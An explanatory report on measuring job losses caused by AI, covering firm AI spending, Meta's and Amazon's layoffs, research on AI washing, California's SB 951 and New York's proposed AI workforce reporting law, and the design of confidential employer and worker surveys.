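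This is hard to reconcile with the idea that firms spend heavily on AI mainly to shrink. But growing firms may simply buy more AI. Adopters were already larger and growing faster before they adopted, so the researchers compared them with later adopters. They also divided each firm's spending by its headcount in the month before adoption, so a firm that was recruiting quickly and buying licences for its recruits would look like a heavier spender. Among sectors, the gains were concentrated in information firms. The researchers work for the two companies that supplied the data.

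Kharazian and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Stevens of firms that hired freelancers through online marketplaces. After ChatGPT came out, the firms that had relied most on freelancers spent less on them and more on AI. For each dollar they cut from freelancers, they spent about three cents more on AI. If AI took over the freelancers' work, it did so at about 3% of the price, but some of the cut may have had other causes, which would make AI look cheaper than it is. Freelancers are not on the payroll, so headcount and layoff notices would not show the loss.

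Low spending is therefore poor evidence of AI washing in layoffs. Suppose a company of 10,000 people spends the median $258 per head on AI, or $2.6 million, and blames AI for 500 job cuts that save $50 million a year. Its AI spending is 5% of the saving, which looks suspiciously small but is more than the ratio Stevens found. The company's claim that AI caused the cuts would be much weaker if it had bought no AI, or had started paying for it only after the employees left. In the second case, the company could still have cut the jobs because it expected AI to replace them, but AI could not already have been doing the work.

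### Data centres

A few technology companies spend far more than other firms. Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, cites a forecast that capital expenditure on technology infrastructure would reach $790 billion in 2026, up from $404 billion in 2025. Barrero and colleagues put AI spending by all private US firms at roughly $280 billion. The two totals overlap because other firms' subscriptions help pay for the data centres.

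Companies such as Amazon and Microsoft build data centres largely to rent out computing power and sell AI services. By contrast, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earned about 98% of its revenue from advertising in the second quarter of 2026. In January Meta (2026) attributed its planned increase in capital expenditure to its AI lab and its core business.

Savings on the company's own staff cannot explain the spending in either case. By October Meta planned to spend $135–145 billion in 2026, or about $1.9 million per employee, some 7,000 times the median in the CFO Survey. If each employee costs Meta $500,000 a year, roughly half of it in shares, dismissing everybody would save about $38 billion a year, and Meta would need almost four years to recover one year's investment. Meta is building these data centres for future products and revenue, and their cost is very weak evidence of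 how many people it wants to employ.

### Cut to fund AI, or replaced by AI

Building data centres can still lead to job losses if a company cuts its wage bill to help pay for them. TechSpot's *Tech layoffs have already passed 100,000 in 2026* (2026) describes Meta's layoff of 8,000 workers as a way to offset its AI investments. Amazon also cut jobs while increasing its capital expenditure, but gave a different reason for the cuts.

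| | Meta | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure, 2025 | $72 billion | About $131 billion |
| Planned for 2026 | $135–145 billion (October) | About $200 billion (February) |
| Job cuts | About 8,000, from May 2026 | About 30,000 corporate jobs, October 2025 and January 2026 |
| Headcount | 78,865 at the end of 2025; 75,472 in June 2026 | Over 1.5 million, mostly in warehouses and delivery |
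| Reason given | Offsetting AI investment, in press accounts | Culture and layers of management |

Meta's June headcount still included most of the 8,000. In July Meta (2026) said that the majority would drop out of the figure by the end of September. If nothing else changed, about 67,500 people would remain, 14% fewer than at the end of 2025. Revenue was growing by more than a quarter, so weak demand is not a plausible reason for the reduction.

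A job cut to fund AI and a job replaced by AI both count as displacement, since the job would have survived without the AI. Only the replaced job involves a labour-saving use of AI, in which software takes over the work. When a company dismisses a team to save money for data centres, the remaining staff absorb the work or nobody does it. The company could make that cut even if its AI tools were useless, so the cut is not evidence of what AI can do. Researchers who count it as automation will overestimate AI's abilities, and those who dismiss it as AI washing will miss jobs lost because of AI investment.

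Layoffs could probably fund only a small part of the spending. At $500,000 a job, cutting 8,000 jobs would save Meta $4 billion a year, about 6% of the increase in its capital expenditure between 2025 and 2026. Between January and October, Meta raised the midpoint of its 2026 spending plan by $15 billion, nearly four times that yearly saving. At an assumed $250,000 a job, Amazon's 30,000 cuts would save $7.5 billion a year, about a tenth of its planned increase.

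A small share can still matter to a company that is short of cash. Meta's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure, was $43.6 billion in 2025. It fell to $784 million in the second quarter of 2026 and to minus $2.1 billion in the third. A saving of $1 billion a quarter would have covered almost half that shortfall, though Meta first had to pay $1.18 billion in severance. Managers who must show investors restraint may also cut jobs because wages are easier to reduce than building contracts.

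Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, rejected both the funding and the AI explanations for the cuts, telling investors in October 2025 that they were not really financially driven. A company planning to invest $200 billion has a reason to say this, and its capital expenditure doesn't show whether he is right.

Meta seems to have had both motives at different points. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*, reports that the company explored cutting some teams by up to 60% and giving the work to AI, then cancelled a second wave of layoffs when its AI agents underdelivered. Klaric (2026), in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, goes further in relaying a Reuters investigation, writing that Meta's leaders had decided on the 60% reduction before chief executive Mark Zuckerberg changed his mind. Disappointing agents would not have been a reason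 to cancel the second wave if its only purpose had been to save money, so replacing staff with AI must have been at least part of the plan.

The mix of people Meta laid off in May fits several explanations. 环球网's *Meta 裁员 8000 人，开发岗、管理岗成“重灾区”* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a Business Insider report, covers 4,665 of the layoffs that Meta itemised in official filings. More than 1,400 were managers and nearly 1,000 were software engineers. Meta has been removing layers of management since 2023, well before AI agents could do much of anyone's job. But coding is among the tasks AI does best. A Meta spokesperson said the reorganisation also involved closing vacancies and moving thousands of employees to priority work, so the company was changing what its staff do as well as reducing their number.

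### What companies tell investors and whom they hire

Company accounts rarely show AI spending separately, so investors often rely on what executives say about it. Axios' *Corporate AI adoption is getting real* (2026) reports a Morgan Stanley analysis in which a quarter of S&P 500 companies cited at least one quantifiable effect of AI in early 2026, up from 13% a year earlier. Numbers are easier to check than general claims, but executives choose which ones to mention.

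Researchers can check such claims against several measures of what firms do. Babina (2026) reviews the available data in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* and warns that datasets capture different things and can lead to different conclusions. Some measure the invention of AI and others its use. Some detect systems that a firm builds but miss those it buys, and some reflect what investors believe about a firm more than what it has done.

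Li (2025), in *AI Washing*, compared talk with hiring at 721 US public companies outside the technology industry between 2016 and 2024. Li first identified the terms that executives used in connection with AI each year, because the vocabulary changed quickly. ChatGPT then sorted the prepared remarks from earnings calls, keeping only those about current, in-house investment that required staff with AI skills. The score for talk is

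talk = 100 × Σ (similarity of term to "AI" × number of mentions) / total words.

The score for action, which Li calls "AI walk", is the percentage of a company's job descriptions in online profiles that contain AI terms. A company with 2,000 such descriptions, ten of which contain AI terms, scores 0.5.

Companies that talked more about AI did not go on to hire more AI specialists, even two years later. Employing specialists, unlike talking about AI, predicted later AI patents. Share prices rose in the short term when executives talked about AI, but companies that did so without hiring specialists did worse over the following 180 trading days. Executives whose pay depended more on the share price were more likely to increase their talk about AI without hiring specialists. Investors therefore seem to reward AI talk briefly, whereas Ma did not find such a reward, on average, for layoffs attributed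 to AI.

Li's measure of action suits companies that build AI better than those that buy it. A retailer that buys a chatbot for its call centre may hire no AI specialists, and most AI spending in the CFO Survey goes on purchases of that kind. Li reduces the problem by removing remarks about outsourcing, but how well this works depends on how clearly executives describe their projects. The data also end in 2024, when generative AI was new to most firms, and executives' earlier remarks may have been about quite different technology.

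### Penalties for exaggerated claims

Regulators have acted against some companies that claimed more automation than they had. Two cases after the Delphia and Global Predictions settlements are more relevant to whether AI has replaced people.

In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled with Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had said the system eliminated the need for human order-taking. The SEC found that people had to step in for the vast majority of orders. It imposed no fine, taking into account Presto's cooperation and finances. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. They alleged he had told investors that AI completed customers' purchases when contract workers in the Philippines were completing them.

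Investigators could test those claims by checking whether a person was involved in each order or purchase. When a company blames AI for a layoff, regulators could at least check whether the software was handling the work on the day the employees left, which is the part of the claim that resembles Presto's.

### What an invoice can show

Spending records are best at ruling out motives. A company with no AI contract has not replaced staff with its own AI systems, though its employees may use free tools. A company that spends far more on AI than it could save in wages is pursuing new products or revenue, even if it also cuts jobs. These tests don't help much with the typical firm, which spends a few hundred dollars per employee and could be trying to improve its reports or to run its accounts department with fewer people.

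The terms of a contract may show more about why a firm adopted AI than the amount it spends. Some vendors charge for each employee who uses the software, so a firm pays them less as its workforce shrinks. Others charge for each conversation or task that the software handles, which is work the firm's own staff don't do. If a firm's payments to these vendors rise as its support team shrinks, a good explanation is that the software is replacing staff. A team may also shrink because customers are leaving, but then the number of conversations should fall too.

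Even a firm's invoices would not settle why it bought the software. A company may pay per conversation so that customers can get answers at night, when nobody was on duty before, and only later notice that it needs fewer people during the day. Its invoices would look much the same as those of a company that had planned to cut the day shift from the start.

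## Reporting laws and better measures of AI-related job loss

Invoices rarely show why a company bought AI or what happened to the people who used to do the work, so lawmakers in several US states want employers to report both. The resulting counts of jobs lost to AI will depend on employers' own accounts, and most employers have a reason to keep the number low. A statistical office would probably get more accurate information by asking employers in confidence about particular staffing decisions, then checking the answers against payroll records, job adverts and workers' reports.

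### What the laws require

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 951 (SB 951), which amends the state's version of the WARN Act. Under the final text (GovBuddy, *SB 951*, 2026), employers that file a layoff notice must add details about AI if AI caused the cuts. New York's legislature passed a broader measure in June, the AI Labor Information Act. Employers would report every year, whether or not they had laid anyone off, and would also report why they use AI (New York State Senate, 2026).

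| | California, SB 951 | New York, AI Labor Information Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Workplaces with 75 or more people | Firms doing business in the state that have more than 50 staff or are publicly traded |
| Trigger | 50 or more layoffs within 30 days, a closure, or a move of 100 miles or more | None; a report is due every 1 March |
| AI's role | Cuts "caused in whole or in substantial part" by AI or other automation | Jobs or hours lost "due in full or in part" to AI |
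| Unfilled posts | Not covered | An estimate, for posts that somebody used to hold |
| Reason for using AI | Not covered | The "objectives" of its use |
| Penalty | Up to $500 a day, and back pay, for failing to give notice | Up to $500 a day for failing to report; less or nothing if the firm complies within 90 days |
| What the state publishes | Summaries of notices and quarterly state totals | Yearly totals by sector, region and firm size |

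A California notice must reach staff and officials 60 days before the layoff. If AI was a substantial cause, the employer must put "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top. It must also give the number, occupation and location of the jobs, the tasks that the technology will take over, and the type of system. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, a law firm's summary, confirms that the thresholds, notice period and penalties have not changed. The California notice is better than the box on New York's WARN form because it names the tasks, and staff can tell whether software really does them.

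The act should apply from 1 January 2027, because it sets no start date and most California bills take effect on 1 January of the following year. Giella gives July 2027, but that is when SB 947, a law on automated dismissals, takes effect, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026). Newsom signed both laws on the same day, and reporters may have confused them.

It is less clear what has happened to New York's act. The Senate passed it 38 to 22 and the Assembly 105 to 35, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). Lawmakers were still pressing Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it on 4 September, according to the local news report *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026). *Full list* (Clark, 2026) counts 40 bills that she signed and 21 that she vetoed in a batch completed on 23 November,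 but it is unconfirmed whether this act was among them. Giella's December overview of state laws mentions only the WARN form for New York, which suggests that the act was not yet in force.

Hochul could veto the bill. The CHRO Association's *New York Senate Passes Bill Mandating Annual AI Workforce Impact Report*, written for personnel chiefs, notes that she has vetoed other substantial AI bills under pressure from business. In November she rejected a requirement that chatbots warn users about inaccurate answers. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reports that she called it inflexible and thought it might breach free-speech protections. The free-speech objection seems weaker against a requirement to file a factual report with a labour department. If she signs, employers would file their first reports on 1 March 2027, according to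 Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill*.

The act covers any firm that does business in New York and has more than 50 employees, but it does not specify where those employees must work or which of them the estimates should include. This would affect the act's figures, because a Texas company with a branch in Buffalo might report all the jobs it lost to AI or only those in Buffalo. The labour department, which would design the forms, could fix this by asking for New York jobs separately.

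Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 took effect in October 2026. Giella reports that employers' WARN notices there must address whether job cuts are connected to AI or other technological changes. If officials read "connected" broadly, a company that cut staff to pay for data centres would have to say yes. It probably would not have to in California, where the technology must be "replacing or automating" the jobs.

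In 2025, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, and three House members introduced a version in June 2026. According to Giella, the bill would require companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor which of their layoffs were related to AI, and their answers would go into a public report. A national law could give every state the same definition of an AI-related layoff. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

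### How California stopped asking about hiring

California's bill started out much broader. The April version would have required 90 days' notice and barred employers from dismissing affected workers during that time, according to *SB 951* (California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement, 2026). It also would have required employers to notify officials when AI led them to stop hiring for a job.

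*SB 951* (2026), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes that hiring notice. Employers would have reported how many posts occupied in the previous quarter they had decided not to fill because of AI, along with the occupations, the tasks and the company that supplied the technology. This part of the bill was the best suited to measuring how firms shrink their workforces, because they seem to use AI to reduce hiring more often than to dismiss people.

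The hiring notice was still in the bill on 20 August, when RCRC's *Bill of the Week* (2026) restated the opposition of California's rural counties. On 31 August the legislature passed a version without the notice. The act instead requires the state's Employment Development Department to send legislators a report on AI and hiring by 1 January 2028. The report must contain "one or more" of four listed items. One is a summary of existing research, so the department could comply without collecting any new data.

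The act defines the hiring stops that the department may study as the permanent end of hiring for an occupation, caused at least partly by AI. This definition is too narrow because it excludes reductions in hiring. For example, it would miss a firm that cuts its yearly intake of graduates from 40 to 28, though that firm offers 12 fewer jobs each year.

In June the bill covered only layoffs "caused in whole" by AI or other automation, as an attorney's analysis for Thomson Reuters (2026) explains. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, objected that this was "nearly impossible to establish". The Assembly committee agreed that few layoffs have a single cause and broadened the test to "in whole or in substantial part".

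To support its argument, the business group wrote that none of New York's WARN notices attributed a layoff solely to AI. But New York's form asks whether technology contributed to a layoff, not whether it was the sole cause. No employer answered yes even to that looser question, so California's broader wording may not produce many yes answers either.

### The Mass Layoff Statistics programme

The US government used to collect employers' reasons for layoffs in a way that gave them less incentive to underreport. The Bureau of Labor Statistics ran the Mass Layoff Statistics programme with state labour agencies from 1995 until budget cuts ended it in 2013. Officials looked for workplaces whose former staff had filed at least 50 new claims for unemployment insurance within five weeks. If the layoff lasted more than 30 days, they contacted the employer to ask why it had happened. The bureau published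 totals without naming companies.

This system had two advantages over a WARN form. Workers' claims triggered the inquiry, so a company could not avoid it by failing to file. An employer that cited automation also faced no headlines or new duties.

Even so, employers hardly ever named automation, one of roughly twenty possible reasons. It accounted for a tiny fraction of layoffs, far behind weak demand, the end of a contract and the end of a season. The low count was probably partly accurate, because firms often automate gradually and let staff leave without replacing them. But it also reflected the method. When officials record one main reason for each layoff, layoffs at a factory that installs robots during a slump will be attributed to the slump. Secrecy alone therefore does not guarantee a good count of jobs lost to technology.

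The bureau had a similar problem with jobs that moved abroad, since an employer that had sent work overseas might give cost-cutting as its reason. From 2004 it also asked whether the layoff involved moving work to another site or company, and whether the work had left the country, so employers could report the move whatever reason they gave. The equivalent question today would be whether software now does any of the work that the departed employees did.

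### Why a public report attracts low answers

Consider a Californian company that is about to lay off support staff, partly because of AI. If it says so, its notice carries the label about technology displacement, and the state publishes a summary. Let *B* be what that costs in bad publicity, union trouble and unwanted attention from politicians. If the company leaves AI out, it risks a fine *F* with probability *q*, the chance that somebody proves AI was a substantial cause. Silence is cheaper whenever

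*q* × *F* < *B*.

At $500 a day for 60 days, the fine *F* would be $30,000. If the chance of being fined, *q*, were 5% (an illustrative figure), silence would cost a company $1,500 on average. If honesty cost the company $100,000, the fine would have to reach $2 million before telling the truth saved it money. A government could instead raise *q* through audits, but it would probably be much cheaper to reduce *B*, the cost of honesty, by keeping the answers confidential.

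An employer that leaves AI out of its notice may face no fine. SB 951 changed what a notice must contain but not the section on fines, which penalises employers that fail to give notice. A court would have to decide whether a company that filed on time but omitted AI had failed to give notice.

New York's act has a similar gap. The fine applies to a firm that "fails to report", so a firm that reports an estimate of zero would avoid it, and the act sets no separate penalty for a bad estimate. The state would publish only totals, so *B* should be smaller than in California, but the act doesn't guarantee that individual reports stay confidential. The same department would read the estimates and impose the fines.

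Some employers will instead be tempted to overstate AI's role in job cuts, and may welcome the label because they want to impress investors. For them, *B* is negative and the risk is AI washing. The best safeguard is staff who know that the software can't do their jobs, and California's notice to them at least lists the tasks it supposedly does.

A vague definition makes all of this easier, because an employer can choose a convenient number without lying. Suppose a company has 200 support agents who answer 2,000 enquiries a day. Customers leave, and enquiries fall to 1,600. The company also installs a chatbot that handles 30% of the remaining enquiries, which leaves 1,120 for people. It now needs only 112 agents, so it lays off 88.

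Without the chatbot, the company would have needed 160 agents, so the chatbot accounts for 48 of the 88 job losses. But if no customers had left, the chatbot would have cut the team from 200 to 140, a loss of 60 jobs. Under an "in whole" test, the company can report zero, since the lost customers also contributed. Under New York's "in part" test, it can report all 88. California asks for the number of layoffs "substantially due" to automation, and a lawyer could defend 0, 48, 60 or 88.

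New York's act doesn't define AI or "displaced" either. Senator George Borrello, a Republican who voted against it, asked on the state Senate floor whether using ChatGPT to write an advert, instead of hiring somebody, would count. It apparently would not under the act's categories, because the firm displaced nobody and left no existing post empty. An economist would count it as displacement if the firm would otherwise have hired somebody.

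### Asking about actions

A survey can avoid some of these problems by asking employers what they did and leaving statisticians to classify the answers. It might ask the following questions.

1. How many people left this team in the past year, and how many of those posts did you refill?
2. Who or what now does the work of the posts you didn't refill: colleagues, a contractor, software, or nobody?
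3. If software does it, when did it start?
4. If the software had not been available, would you have refilled the post?

A manager can answer the first three questions without having a view on why the company adopted AI, or choosing between "efficiency" and "fewer staff", options that overlap in most surveys. The fourth requires a guess, but guessing about one post the manager knows well is easier than estimating AI's effect on the whole firm.

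Different people should answer different parts, with the payroll office counting leavers and recruits and the team's manager describing what the software does.

Jobs that were never created need a separate question, such as whether the firm dropped or reduced a planned expansion because its current staff could handle more work with AI. This would cover Borrello's advert and the accounting firm whose extra capacity made a planned expansion less necessary. The answers would be less reliable than those to the other questions, since firms keep fewer records of plans than of departures.

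Who collects the answers matters as much as how the questions are worded. In the United States, a federal law on statistical confidentiality bars agencies from using answers collected under it for enforcement, and officials who disclose them can go to prison. A labour department that also issues fines cannot easily promise firms the same protection. The Census Bureau could add the questions to its business survey, which already asks about AI every two weeks. Statisticians could also run a list experiment on some of the firms to estimate motives.

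### Checking the answers

Payroll records can confirm only some of the answers. Suppose a firm reports that 12 people left a department, that it refilled eight of the posts, and that software does the work of three of the other four. If the payroll records identify departments, they will show the 12 departures and eight recruits, but not who or what now does the work of the four unfilled posts. Still, a firm that reports departures and recruits accurately is more believable on the answers nobody can check, and a firm that gets them wrong may need a second interview.

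The records that US employers send to state unemployment-insurance offices each quarter would be a good basis for measuring AI-related job loss, because they cover nearly all employees. In most states, though, they list each person's pay but not their occupation, so a bank could replace 50 clerks with 50 engineers and its employee count would not change. Adding an occupation code would be a modest change to a form that employers already file, and it would provide the larger samples needed to distinguish a moderate effect on jobs from no effect.

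On 21 May 2026 Newsom gave the Employment Development Department 90 days to build a dashboard that uses unemployment-insurance data to show AI's effects on employment, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. The dashboard will mostly miss graduates who have never had a job if it relies on benefit claims, but it could show slower hiring if it uses the quarterly payroll records. The order also requires the department to summarise what businesses report about technology's role in their hiring decisions.

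Workers can provide a second account of the department their employer describes. The existing comparison of executives and employees drew the two groups from different firms. A statistical agency could instead use payroll records to sample workers at the firms in its employer survey and ask them who or what now does the work of colleagues who left.

Two accounts also make it possible to estimate what both sides miss. Statisticians do something similar when they estimate how many people a census failed to count. Suppose that in 1,000 departments, managers report that software replaced a post in 60, workers report it in 90, and both report it in 45. If the two make mistakes independently, the estimated true number is

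(60 × 90) / 45 = 120.

Managers reported 45 of the 90 cases that workers identified, which implies that managers admit about half of all cases and that there were about 120 in total. Managers and workers named 105 departments between them, so both groups missed about 15.

The estimate depends heavily on both assumptions behind it. It will be too high if workers blame AI for jobs lost for other reasons. For example, if 15 of the reports that came only from workers were mistaken, the estimate would fall from 120 to 100. If some replacements are hard for anyone to see, such as a job that the firm never created, both sides will miss the same cases and the estimate will be too low.

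New York could use this method on its WARN notices. Nobody knows what share of affected companies tick the automation box, so the count of zero means little. The state could survey a random sample of the nearly 28,300 workers in those notices and ask whether software took over their tasks. If a fifth of them could name the software, the state would know that the box was failing to record automation.

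Job adverts and AI-usage data are available sooner but measure job loss less directly. Adverts show within days that a firm has stopped recruiting for a role, but not why. Usage data can show that software has begun to handle a certain kind of work. The developer Anthropic publishes an index of how people use its chatbot, and the Assembly committee cites the index's finding that California ranks fifth for AI use among the states and Washington, D.C. To monitor job loss, an agency would need more specific data, such as the number of customer conversations that a vendor's software completed for each firm. It could then check whether that number rose as the firm's support team shrank.

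The table compares what each source covers, how using it alone would distort a count of jobs lost to AI, and how long its figures take to appear.

| Source | Coverage | Likely direction of error | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoff notices that name AI | Large layoffs | Too low | None for a notice; up to three months or more for quarterly totals |
| Annual reports under New York's act | Firms with more than 50 staff or public shares | Probably too low, though "in part" allows high answers | 6 to 18 months |
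| Confidential employer survey about actions | A sample of firms of any size | Somewhat low, because managers miss some cases | Weeks to months |
| Payroll records | Nearly all employees | Too high if every lost job counts as AI's doing | About half a year for official US totals |
| Unemployment claims | People who lose jobs and qualify for benefits | Too low, because they miss reduced hiring | About a week |
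| Worker survey | People in work, including those who use AI unofficially | High where workers suspect AI wrongly; low for posts that never existed | Weeks to months |
| Job adverts | Posts that firms advertise | High when weak demand stops recruiting; low when old adverts stay up | Days |
| AI-usage data | Customers of vendors that share data | Too high if all the work that AI does counts as lost jobs | Days to months, depending on the vendor |

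New York's delay is long because a firm would report a job lost in January 2026 on 1 March 2027, and the state would have another 120 days to publish its totals. By then the AI tools responsible might be two generations old. No single measure in the table is good enough, but their errors run in different directions. If confidential employer answers implied that AI had removed 0.4% of jobs in an industry, and employment at its AI-using firms had fallen 1.5% relative to comparable firms, the true figure would probably lie between the two. Repeating the comparison each quarter would show whether the gap was closing.

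### Singapore's example

Singapore already has much of this system. The research department of its Ministry of Manpower runs representative surveys and links them to administrative data, according to *When Does AI Augment Work?* (Wu, Ziems and colleagues, 2026), a paper that came out of a workshop. Three of the contributors work at the ministry, so they know the data well but may also view them favourably.

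The ministry found that 28.5% of firms had adopted AI, and that 70.7% of the adopters reported higher worker productivity. More firms had redesigned jobs (18.9%) than cut headcount (6.2%). The last two figures are most likely shares of adopters. If so, fewer than 2% of all Singaporean firms had cut headcount because of AI.

Asking about job redesign as well as headcount is sensible because it lets a firm report change without admitting that it cut jobs. But the answers still come from the employer. The ministry has the administrative data, so it could check whether payroll fell at firms that reported cuts and at firms that reported only redesign. The results would be more informative than another adoption rate.

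Openings for entry-level professionals, managers, executives and technicians rose from 32,500 in December 2025 to 32,800 in March 2026. This increase of less than 1% offers little reassurance because it could easily be seasonal. Wu and colleagues call the evidence incomplete and recommend combining surveys of employers and employees with administrative records, job adverts and interviews. They also say official figures leave out unofficial AI use and the time people spend checking AI's output.

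They mainly propose that organisations keep a workflow record of how a task was done before AI, what the AI now does, and who checks it and corrects its errors. They intend it as a test of whether AI really helps workers. It would also give anyone measuring displacement a baseline, written before the company had a layoff to explain. An employer could still write a flattering record, but it would be harder to invent one after the event.

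### Cost, privacy and tangled causes

Business groups object first to the cost. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 951 over compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Borrello called New York's bill "very onerous" because of its $500 daily fine. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 951* (2026) put the state's cost for an earlier, broader version at $1.8 million to set up and at least $400,000 a year to run.

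A sample would be much cheaper than a report from every firm. To estimate a share of about 10% to within two percentage points, a survey needs roughly 860 replies:

1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.02² ≈ 864.

At the CFO Survey's response rate of 24%, that means inviting about 3,600 firms. Borrello himself said the labour department could survey employers if it wanted to know AI's effect on jobs. The saving shrinks if legislators want figures by industry, since the same precision in each of 20 industries would take about 17,000 replies. Combining several quarters would reduce the number of replies needed in each quarter but delay the results.

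A sample can't replace layoff notices, though, because the notices give workers 60 days to look for new jobs before they are laid off and show local agencies which skills those workers have. It makes sense to keep the notices for these purposes without treating their totals as a measure of AI's effect.

The Chamber of Commerce also argued that California should have waited for the layoff-law review that Newsom ordered in May. The argument has some merit, since a review might have produced a clearer definition. But the final act added only a few lines to an existing notice, and waiting would have left the state without them.

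Privacy is a more serious objection to the combined design than to the laws, because the design would join data on pay, staffing and software use that separate organisations now hold. A hostile government or a careless official could do real harm with the combined data. The usual protections are to replace names with codes before joining the files, to do the work inside the statistical agency and to publish nothing about small groups. If a county has only one bank, for example, the agency should publish that bank's figures only as part of a regional total. In Denmark, researchers can use registers to study workers and workplaces together under such rules.

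AI-usage data need tighter limits because prompts can contain customers' details and trade secrets. An agency needs only counts of completed tasks by type and month, not the prompts themselves, and vendors may already hold those counts for billing. Workers should also be able to report that they use an unapproved chatbot without their employer finding out. These protections reduce the risk but don't remove it, and some companies will refuse to take part because a later government could change the rules.

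The objection that AI's effect can't be separated from other causes is partly right. In the support-centre example, no data will show whether the chatbot eliminated 48 jobs or 60, because 12 of the losses depend on both the chatbot and the drop in customers. But an official who had only the company's answer would face a range from 0 to 88. The number of enquiries and the share that the chatbot handles narrow it to 48 to 60, which is precise enough to decide how much retraining to fund.

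Statisticians can compare many firms that adopted AI earlier with similar firms that adopted it later, and check whether the difference in employment matches what managers reported. If managers attribute 50 lost jobs to AI and the comparison suggests 200, either the managers are missing most of the effect or the early adopters were shrinking for other reasons. Workers' answers and job adverts could help show which explanation is right. Borrello's firm has no payroll entry or advert for the advertising writer it never hired, so comparing it with similar firms may be the only way to detect the missing job.
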